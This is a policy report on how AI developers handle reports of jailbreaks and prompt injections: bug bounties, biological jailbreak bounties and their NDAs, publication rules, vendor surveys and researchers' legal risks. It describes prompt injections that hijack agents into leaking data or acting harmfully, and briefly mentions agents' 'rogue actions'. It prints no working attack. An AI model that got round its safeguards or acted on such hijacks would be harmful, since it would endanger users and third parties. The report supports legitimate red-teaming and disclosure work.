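That case is weaker for model flaws, because a business that runs a service on a model can add its own safeguards if it knows about a jailbreak. Without a common name for a jailbreak, two researchers may also describe the same one without realising it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has dealt with it.

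Other organisations can fill some of the gap. CERT/CC has published a note, under its own number, on two jailbreaks that affect ChatGPT and the products of at least six other companies. It considers each jailbreak low severity on its own. The public can cite a CERT/CC number, but the number doesn't oblige OpenAI to respond.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty on Bugcrowd for risks of abuse that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The first of its three categories covers agents. OpenAI will pay for reports of a prompt injection that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. It will also pay for reports that one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm.

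The bounty also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade suspensions or bans. A bug that gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions still belongs in the Security Bug Bounty. Staff may transfer reports between the two programmes.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes the general conditions every finding must meet. The finding must be a fault in the design or implementation of a current product, an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps for fixing it. Any account used as the victim must be the researcher's own test account. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news aggregator's summary. This is a small fraction of what an exceptional security bug can earn.

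OpenAI also requires a prompt injection hijack to be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. A threshold saves its staff from investigating results they can't repeat, but 50 per cent is high for an attack that can reach many people at once. If 1,000 agents read a web page where an attacker has planted text, a hijack that works 30 per cent of the time will take over about 300 of them but won't qualify for the reward.

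The threshold is also hard to apply because OpenAI doesn't specify a number of attempts in its announcement. Suppose a researcher tries a hijack ten times. If its true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, she will see fewer than five successes about 38 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 40 per cent, she will see five or more about 37 per cent of the time. Luck could therefore decide whether a borderline finding earns anything, so she would do well to run many more attempts and report the full count.

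Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI's examples are trivial jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to "user harm" and it can fix them in discrete steps. This exception fits jailbreaks poorly because they usually endanger people other than the user. The requirement for discrete steps also repeats OpenAI's original reason for excluding jailbreaks.

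The announcement contains no rule on publication. If OpenAI transfers a report to the Security Bug Bounty, that programme's confidentiality rule probably applies.

### The bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in one field, biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications in July to test ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for its users, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) did the same for GPT-5 a month later. In both rounds, a participant had to find a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten of OpenAI's safety questions, starting from a fresh conversation. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation.

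The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was narrower. OpenAI cut the test to five questions, which it described as concerning only biology, and accepted only attacks on GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent. It also dropped the $10,000 prize it had offered in 2025 to the first team to get every question answered with several prompts instead of one. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward.

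| Model | Applications | Questions | Main reward | What the NDA covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 to 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | All prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | All prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | All prompts, completions, findings and communications |
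| GPT-5.6 onward | From 9 July 2026, no closing date | Not announced | $50,000 | Not announced |

The NDA in the first three rounds is very broad. It covers prompts and "completions" (the model's answers), which there are good safety reasons to keep secret. It also covers "findings", which would include a plain statement that somebody had broken the safeguards, and "communications", which would presumably include OpenAI's replies. If so, a participant whose jailbreak OpenAI rejected could not publish the rejection and ask other experts whether it was fair. OpenAI announced no end date for any of these duties. Anthropic's comparable NDA is just as open-ended, but Anthropic does tell participants that they may disclose their membership.

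In the first three rounds, OpenAI promised the $25,000 only to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, and it could choose whether to pay smaller awards for partial success. A researcher who succeeded a day after someone else could therefore receive nothing and still have to keep her work secret.

The newest programme still requires accepted applicants to sign an NDA, but OpenAI no longer describes what the agreement covers. OpenAI presents the programme as a continuation of the GPT-5.5 bounty and doesn't ask that bounty's applicants to apply again, so the NDA probably covers the same things as before, though OpenAI may have narrowed it. Applicants can only find out by reading the contract, which they should also check for an end date and for permission to warn governments or other developers.

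Reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were largely critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Users objected that the NDA would silence participants, who would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the subject interested them but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence about how many capable researchers stayed away, and OpenAI has not announced how many applied or succeeded.

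Other users complained that people outside the bounty programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. They can send one through the feedback form, and OpenAI's safe harbour may cover their research. But OpenAI sets no deadline for replying to reports sent through the form, offers no reward for them, and sets no publication date. A researcher who reported a jailbreak that exposes dangerous biological information would have little assurance that the right team had seen it.

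### How OpenAI reports other companies' bugs

OpenAI also finds bugs in software that it did not write, and it gives itself more freedom than it gives its own bounty participants. It announced its approach in June 2025 and published a version dated 22 September that year. Under that version, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports bugs privately, usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer explicitly consents, and commits to no strict timeline.

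OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company left the timeline open because it expected its models to find more bugs, and increasingly complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend when it shortened its deadlines in November 2026. The two arguments can both be true, since a bug can be both harder to fix and easier to rediscover. But easier rediscovery is a strong reason to set some limit, because users of a vulnerable product are in danger until it is fixed.

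What OpenAI keeps for itself is a list of circumstances in which it may publish without consent. OpenAI may do so if:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the bug;
- the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond;
- the vendor is unlikely to act, or has not acted diligently after receiving the report;
- publication is essential to protect the rights, safety or property of OpenAI, its users or the public;
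- the law requires publication.

OpenAI may also go ahead if it and the vendor disagree materially about how severe the bug is or how to patch it. It doesn't need the vendor's consent to inform organizations that handle vulnerability reports, including CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

The rules for people who report to OpenAI contain none of these exceptions. A researcher who reports a serious bug through the Security Bug Bounty and hears nothing for six months must still keep the details confidential until the security team releases them, or risk losing her safe harbour. In the same position, OpenAI could publish or take the matter to CISA. In the first three biological bounties, the NDA covers participants' findings, and OpenAI announced no exception for faults it fails to fix.

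A company may reasonably trust its own judgment about publication more than a stranger's. OpenAI's security engineers review each report before it is sent to others, while anyone may enter its bounty, including people who would publish too early or misjudge the danger. That risk is a better reason to set conditions on publication, such as notice to OpenAI or an independent opinion, than to leave the decision to the company whose product is at fault. OpenAI also writes that it generally won't take part in bug bounties when it reports flaws to others. Whatever its reason, it thereby avoids accepting another company's publication terms in exchange for a reward.

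In October 2026, OpenAI further developed its approach to reporting flaws in other organizations' software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, which is based on its experience with PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The plan lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first, so the recipient of a report has control, just as OpenAI does when it receives one.

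### The open-weight challenge and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a more public approach with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. When it released them in August 2025, it also announced a $500,000 red-teaming challenge that invited researchers around the world to find and report new risks, according to Dataconomy (2025). Unlike the biological bounties, the challenge wasn't limited to a vetted list of researchers. Secrecy was also less useful for these models because OpenAI couldn't recall them. Some people didn't wait for the contest. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, for example, immediately announced a jailbreak of the models on social media.

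However, a public contest does not in itself give researchers permission to publish, and OpenAI has not made such contests its standard. Its next bounty for a model on its own servers, GPT-5, opened later that month and required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have been an obvious time for OpenAI to open a new channel. Astra is the first model OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve of the test requests, although other safeguards may still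 block such requests.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, and that a rapid-response programme would investigate new findings around the clock. A shared rating would help researchers, who now have to guess how each company will grade their work. But OpenAI gave no address for the programme and no terms for outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, mentions external jailbreak testing but also doesn't explain how other researchers can take part.

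OpenAI does not appear to have opened a public channel for jailbreaks since then. The posts on its *Security* news page between the launch and 7 October were about a programme for defenders and a campaign to copy OpenAI's models. The larger rewards introduced in November apply to the Security Bug Bounty. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI also hired a start-up, Cathedral Systems, to test its defences at that time, but this is a private arrangement with one company. On 29 October the page for the biological bounty still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI promises there to tell participants about future changes, so it may have added Astra without a public announcement.

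A researcher who finds a cyber jailbreak in Astra in December 2026 therefore has few options. The Security Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, the Safety Bug Bounty accepts them only at OpenAI's discretion, and the private programme covers biology. She can use the feedback form or write to disclosure@, but neither route sets a date when she may publish.

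## How do other developers compare?

A researcher whose jailbreak of ChatGPT also works on Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok has to report it again under each developer's own rules. Google gives researchers more freedom to publish than OpenAI does, but its reward programme excludes jailbreaks. xAI provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks, with no terms attached. Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to run a public bounty for flaws of any kind.

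### Google

Google began paying outsiders to report bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. Over the next year it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to change something, which is close to the rate for Google's other reward programmes.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for bugs in its AI products. It had already paid more than $430,000 for AI bugs by then, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top standard reward is $20,000 for a "rogue action" by a flagship product, which presumably means a harmful action the user didn't ask for. Google multiplies each reward by between 0.8 and 1.2 depending on the quality of the report, according to the *AI Safety Index*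 (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a maximum of $30,000, which probably includes further bonuses.

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its reward programme from the start, and it gave three reasons in the 2024 post. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and blocking them all may not be feasible.

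Google's point about sessions applies to a jailbreak that makes Gemini swear, but not to one that gets help with a weapon, because a weapon endangers people outside the session. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the problem of duplicates in their biological bounties by reserving the full reward for universal jailbreaks, which must get the model to answer a fixed list of questions. Such a bounty can be worth its cost even if the company can't block every jailbreak, since each fix may make the next jailbreak harder to find. Google has good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't rule out paying for some.

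Google acknowledged that researchers kept asking for jailbreaks to be included in its reward programme, and it planned grants for selected people to study them and work out how to recognise duplicates. But it did not promise to widen the programme, and the 2025 version still excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" (roughly, models behaving in ways their makers didn't intend). According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google said it cared deeply about these problems but that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with content. It asks people to report them through the feedback function inside each product.

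Google's exclusion of prompt injections may be narrower than it sounds. Longpre and colleagues, who surveyed reporting systems using interviews from summer 2025, found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent only content violations elsewhere. Google may have tightened its rules that October. It may also judge attacks by their results, in which case text planted in an email would qualify if it made Gemini delete the victim's files, but not if it only made Gemini write something rude. Finders who can show harm to someone else's account or data have a better chance of a reward.

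Google sets no deadline for answering a report. In the general rules for its reward programmes, as they stood in February 2025, it pledges to "respond promptly and fix bugs in a sensible timeframe". It's not clear that even this pledge covers the feedback buttons. Google's staff also have trouble with intermittent flaws, and in the 2024 post they describe not knowing whether a report is mistaken or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

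Google asks for "reasonable notice" before publication and time to fix the problem, and it makes that time a condition of the reward. A finder who publishes too early will usually lose the reward, although Google considers each case separately. Selling the bug to a broker usually forfeits it too. But Google also writes that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it does not try to control which issues finders disclose or how. Its staff comment on drafts if finders share them. Google expects notice of publication even for reports that it neither rewarded nor fixed, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the finder still chooses the date.

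Google's terms are better for the finder than Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules for software bugs, which allow publication only if the company agrees. Google wrote the terms for reports to its reward programmes, and in 2024 it confirmed that they apply to AI bugs as to any others. It didn't address jailbreaks sent through the feedback buttons. Those reports earn no reward, so the strictest penalty in the rules, losing the reward, would not apply.

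Researchers who test Google's products risk losing their accounts. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and Google says these let journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. But it also advises anyone who tests its products to use a separate account, because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables during testing.

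Google is stricter with the testers it hires. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, pays outside firms such as Apollo Research to test models before release. It told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes its own high-level summaries of their findings and has the final say over what goes into them.

### Meta and xAI

According to the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, Meta opened its bounty for Meta AI in 2023 and restricts it to privacy and security issues. These include model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Rewards range from $500 to $30,000. A finder must report and delete any private data she accidentally finds, and give Meta "reasonable time" to investigate before she publishes. Meta's safe harbour applies only if she acts in good faith and complies fully with the terms.

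Meta therefore offers payment for reports of training-data leaks, but probably not for reports of ordinary jailbreaks. The institute's listed routes for participants include GitHub and an address for reports about the use of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Someone who finds a jailbreak could try either, but might not get an answer. Meta had not updated these arrangements since it released its newer Muse Spark model in April 2026.

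In its summary, the institute credits Meta with bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed evidence in the same report describes a programme limited to privacy and security. The detailed evidence is more reliable, since the Future of Life Institute's earlier comparison, from 2025, gave the same restriction.

xAI does name a place for jailbreaks. In the security contact file on its website, xAI asks people to send "model safety issues (prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc)" to its AI safety team at safety@x.ai. This is easier to find than the equivalent address at Anthropic, and the instruction is plainer than anything OpenAI tells the finder of a jailbreak. But xAI gives no time for a reply, offers no reward, and sets no rule about publication. The file, as it stood in February 2026, also had an expiry date of 7 June 2026, so a finder should check that the instructions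 are still current before she relies on them.

For ordinary security bugs xAI runs a bounty on HackerOne with four levels of reward:

- $250 to $750 for low-severity bugs;
- $1,000 to $3,000 for medium severity;
- $5,000 to $7,000 for high severity;
- $10,000 to $20,000 for critical bugs.

xAI's bounty explicitly excludes model behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI usually assessed bounty reports within about a day and resolved them within about three weeks, and that finders had to keep everything confidential until xAI closed the report. Those times don't show how quickly xAI handles reports sent to the safety address. In the contact file, xAI also tells bounty participants that they take part at their own risk, and caps the damages they could recover from it at $200.

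In Seoul in 2024, xAI joined the companies that promised to "incentivize" outsiders to find and report problems. It provides an address for reporting jailbreaks but doesn't pay for reports, which is a weak incentive. It also doesn't offer public thanks for reporting a jailbreak, though it does for a software bug.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute could not identify a public bug bounty at Mistral, the leading French developer, or at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. Its earlier comparison also found none at DeepSeek or at Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then known. Mistral and Zhipu both made the Seoul promise, and they have not kept it unless they reward outside findings in some less visible way.

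The institute looked for structured programmes that reward or formally recognise people who find flaws. It would not have counted an unadvertised mailbox, so a company without a bounty may still read reports. It credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and noted that Alibaba divides safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. An outsider could not learn from either arrangement where to send a report or whether to expect a reply.

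If a developer has no bounty programme, a finder isn't bound by bounty terms. She could publish a jailbreak of a DeepSeek model without forfeiting a reward or breaching an NDA. But she would have no promise of safe harbour, and the company's ordinary terms of use might still forbid her tests. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of many of their models. An embargo on a flaw in those models would protect fewer people, because the companies can't recall downloaded copies.

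### Policies at 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods studied how the industry beyond the well-known companies above treats reports. Their 2025 paper, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, covers 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the names from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, because so many companies call themselves AI companies with little basis. They then looked for each company's policy in security contact files, on the main bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own website.

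Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of the AI companies, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and the remaining 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. The researchers compared the 64 per cent that had some channel with the 72 per cent of Fortune 100 companies that run bounties. This makes the AI companies look better than they should, because only about 40 per cent of them ran bounties. However, many of them are also much younger and smaller than any Fortune 100 company.

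Only 48 of the 264, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make their own models did much better than average. Of these, 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws or listed AI products as in scope, and only 8 per cent had no channel. Among companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning, 68 per cent had no channel, though the researchers point out that many of those products are also harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot. The 36 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that somebody who has broken a well-known model will find no channel, but that is a real risk for somebody who has broken a product built on one.

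Having a channel does not mean that the company accepts a given flaw. These are the shares that Piao and colleagues found in scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Flaws described in traditional security terms, such as access to data | 90% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
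| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

The percentages for AI flaws must be based on at most about 48 of the 264 companies, the number whose policies mention AI. If they were based on all 264, 187 companies would accept prompt injections, but only 168 have a policy. The base is probably smaller than 48 for some rows, because a policy may mention AI without taking a position on every kind of flaw. So at most about 13 of the 264 companies, or 5 per cent, expressly accept jailbreaks.

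Google's reasons help explain the order of the rows. Companies accept flaws that resemble software bugs, with an identifiable victim and something to repair, and reject flaws in what a model says. But nine of the companies offered higher rewards for the AI flaws they accept than for conventional bugs, while four offered lower ones.

Policies that mention AI are also more complete in other respects. About 67 per cent of them contain a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of policies that don't mention AI. About 65 per cent address response times, compared with 31 per cent, although this can include a warning that AI reports will take longer. The gap is much smaller on publication, with guidance on disclosure in 56 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 50 per cent of the others.

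Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors by their attitude to AI flaws. They call 46 vendors proactive because they specify which AI issues they want reported or provide some other way to report them. Another 115 are silent, meaning they accept reports of ordinary bugs but don't discuss AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", which covers both vendors that dismiss AI reports and those with no way to report anything. If all 96 companies without a channel belong in that last group, only seven vendors turn AI reports away. Far more vendors seem to have neglected AI reports than rejected them, which is mildly encouraging, since a company that has never considered the question may be easier to persuade than one that has said no.

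The study also compares the policies with real events and academic research. It started with 1,130 incidents in the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and a list of 359 papers on AI security. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only incidents involving vendors with AI policies, which left 320. They analysed 260 of the papers, published at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the version by Piao, Li and Woods for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, gives these smaller numbers, which describe the evidence more accurately. The new title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which use the phrase to explain why a feature open to misuse may need protection against large-scale exploitation instead of a simple fix.

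They concluded that vendors' policies had lagged behind both the research and the incidents. The earliest mention of AI in a policy dates from 2018. Vendors and academics both concentrate on technical attacks, but most recorded incidents concern unsafe content, the material that bounties most often exclude.

This mismatch is real, but the database probably exaggerates it. Journalists and users supply many of the entries, and they notice a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice more readily than they notice data being quietly stolen through a planted instruction. The filter also limits the comparison to vendors that had already addressed AI. The finding shows that content flaws cause most of the harm people see and record, which may not be most of the harm overall.

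### Twelve reporting systems and what "public disclosure" covers

Longpre and colleagues looked at far fewer policies in more detail, comparing 12 reporting systems. Four were forms from developers (one each from Anthropic and Google, two from OpenAI), and eight came from outside bodies such as CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. They chose prominent examples, so their counts can't be extended to the industry. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the OpenAI and Anthropic reporting routes existed.

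Only Anthropic's HackerOne form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database let a reporter stay anonymous. Eight systems share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Nine "allow public disclosure", which sounds as if a reporter can usually expect to publish.

None of the four developer forms in the survey both accepts ordinary jailbreaks and counts as allowing publication. Three of them, Anthropic's on HackerOne, Google's for AI bugs and OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, are among the nine forms that Longpre and colleagues counted as allowing publication. All three exclude ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI repeated the exclusion when it opened its separate safety bounty in 2026, and Anthropic did so when it replaced its HackerOne programme. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, is the natural place to report a harmful answer, but it is not among the nine.

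Outsiders run the remaining six: CERT/CC, the OECD, Mozilla's bounty for AI flaws and three public registers of AI failures. Several exist largely to publish what they receive, so they naturally allow publication. These outsiders can't release a finder from an NDA or a developer's terms of use, or make a developer reply.

The single tick for "public disclosure" also doesn't show how much the three developer programmes differ over software bugs. Google lets the finder publish after reasonable notice, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require their agreement first. If "allows" means that the finder can publish without the company's permission, only Google's programme allows it.

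### What the Future of Life Institute graded

The Future of Life Institute published its Summer 2026 grades in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). Anthropic came first and Mistral last, and no company scored higher than a C+.

| Company | Overall grade | Points | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
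| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades cover safety practice in general. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, from whistleblower protection to military use, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades. Bug bounties are one of six indicators under risk assessment, along with others such as dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. The experts gave each area a single grade and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators, so readers can't work out a grade for bounties from the published figures, let alone one for openness.

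Companies score better on the bounty indicator if they offer structured incentives to report flaws in a model's behaviour. The indicator records confidentiality rules but doesn't treat freedom to publish as the goal. Google lets finders publish, while Anthropic requires people who find biological jailbreaks to keep them confidential, yet both have a C+ for risk assessment. The ranking puts Anthropic first and Google third, so it is not a reliable guide to where finders can speak most freely.

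The evidence on bounties was also incomplete. The experts saw an entry on OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5, which the institute called public although participants had to apply or be invited. The entry omits OpenAI's two open bounties, on security and on safety, both running before the 3 June cut-off. Companies could fill such gaps by answering the institute's survey, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and those four ranked lowest. Their low grades may reflect poor practices or too little evidence about their practices, and the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling which. Microsoft, which signed the White House promise on outside reporting, is not among the nine companies graded.

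### The channels side by side

The table lists each company's channels separately because the rules often differ more between channels at one company than between companies. Each date is that of the terms or of the latest account of them.

| Developer and channel | Scope | Pay | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: HackerOne bug bounty (May 2026) | Software bugs; no jailbreaks | Paid; full scale not given in the rules | Only after Anthropic's written confirmation; no deadline |
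| Anthropic: biological bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | NDA; express permission needed even after a fix |
| Anthropic: cyber programme (August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the finder has coordinated the timing |
| Anthropic: modelbugbounty@ (May 2026) | Other jailbreaks | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI: Security Bug Bounty (November 2025; rewards November 2026) | Software bugs; no jailbreaks | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Only after OpenAI's authorisation; 90 days is a target |
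| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents and other abuse; jailbreaks only by exception | Up to $7,500 | None announced |
| OpenAI: biological bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | NDA; details not announced |
| OpenAI: feedback form (November 2025) | Other model flaws | None | None stated |
| Google: AI reward programme (October 2025) | Security and abuse bugs in AI products; no jailbreaks | Up to $20,000 before bonuses | Finder decides, after reasonable notice |
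| Google: feedback inside products (October 2025) | Jailbreaks and other content problems | None stated | None stated |
| Meta: bug bounty (June 2026) | Privacy and security, including training-data leaks | $500 to $30,000 | After reasonable time for Meta to investigate |
| xAI: HackerOne bounty (February 2026; publication rule June 2026) | Software bugs; no model behaviour | $250 to $20,000 | Confidential until xAI closes the report |
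| xAI: safety@x.ai (February 2026) | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | None stated | None stated |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud (June 2026) | No public bounty identified | None | No bounty terms |

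## What legal and practical risks does a researcher run?

A researcher takes on risk before she reports anything, because finding a jailbreak usually means trying to make a model break its rules. Her first prompt may breach the developer's contract. Depending on what she asks for and what the model returns, she may also face a claim under computer-misuse or copyright law, or even commit a crime. But the most likely consequence is that the developer closes her account.

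### Breaching the usage policy

People who use a commercial model accept the developer's terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what users may not do with the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, so the developer can close the user's account or take legal action. The paper reports that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work in published red-teaming research, including jailbreaks.

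Under its Usage Policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic forbids users to bypass its safeguards intentionally, for example by "jailbreaking or prompt injection", without its prior authorisation. Participants in its biological bounty programme have that authorisation. Researchers who accept its open invitation to email jailbreaks may not have it, because inviting people to report jailbreaks doesn't clearly permit them to create jailbreaks. They can email disclosure@ beforehand to ask whether their planned research fits Anthropic's disclosure policy.

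The Usage Policy's rule against breaking into computers and networks has an exception for some security research. Users may test systems they own, systems whose owner has agreed, and systems covered by an authorised bug bounty. This mainly protects someone who uses Claude to test a bank's website with the bank's consent, not someone who tests Claude itself. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users looser safeguards for their security work but not general permission to attack the safeguards.

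Anthropic announced the new policy on 8 October, and most headlines were about its ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, according to law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reported that Anthropic said the ban would not apply to model testing and research. A researcher who insults Claude for an experiment therefore has a clearer assurance than one who jailbreaks it to report the flaw.

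### Losing the account

Anthropic can suspend or close an account if it merely suspects a breach. The November version of its policy added the option of a warning, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary by a service that tracks changes in company terms. A warning would give a researcher a chance to explain herself, but Anthropic doesn't promise to send one. If it bans her, opening a new account or using a colleague's is also a breach. Anthropic says that a blocked request is not in itself a sign of a violation.

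Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had the most suspensions. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or why the companies suspended them.

In the best-documented case, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him twice after he first reported his results, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban for users who try to infringe other people's intellectual property.

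Midjourney had a legitimate interest in stopping users from making infringing images, and Southen's prompts were meant to test whether users could make them. But Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that the company banned him without warning or justification. The first bans also followed his public report, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity mattered more to the company than the prompts.

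In China, Baidu suspended researchers' accounts after repeated failed attempts to jailbreak its Ernie chatbot. This limited their experiments on Ernie, which they also left out of their main study because Baidu had optimised it for Chinese. The same team reported no trouble testing OpenAI's models, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, and the Copyright Office lists several other studies of commercial models that went ahead without apparent penalties. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Suspension therefore seems to be an unpredictable risk rather than a routine response to research.

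An unpredictable risk can still change what people study. A researcher who loses her account may also have to stop unrelated work that depends on the same model. Meta's Llama models are popular with red-teamers partly because anyone can download and test them without an account that Meta could close. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers may worry about hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

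For developers, the number of banned accounts makes it hard to identify researchers who were banned. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many belonged to researchers. If one in 1,000 did, staff would have to find those 1,450 accounts among a far larger number that the company had good reason to ban.

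### Computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. A developer could argue that jailbreaking its model is unauthorised use. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues take this risk seriously but acknowledge that the law is complicated for attacks on AI models. The researcher usually logs in to her own account and sends text through the ordinary interface, which looks much less like a break-in than using a stolen password does.

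Their closest example from generative AI is a copyright case, *New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, so the allegation is weak evidence of how the company would treat a researcher who reported a jailbreak privately.

Breaking the same law can also be a crime. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Testing a jailbreak that helps with hacking probably fits that definition, but testing whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants may not.

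Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and sells a service that addresses the gap, but Cohen's reading fits the department's definition. The policy concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't prevent a developer from suing.

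### The copyright rule against circumvention

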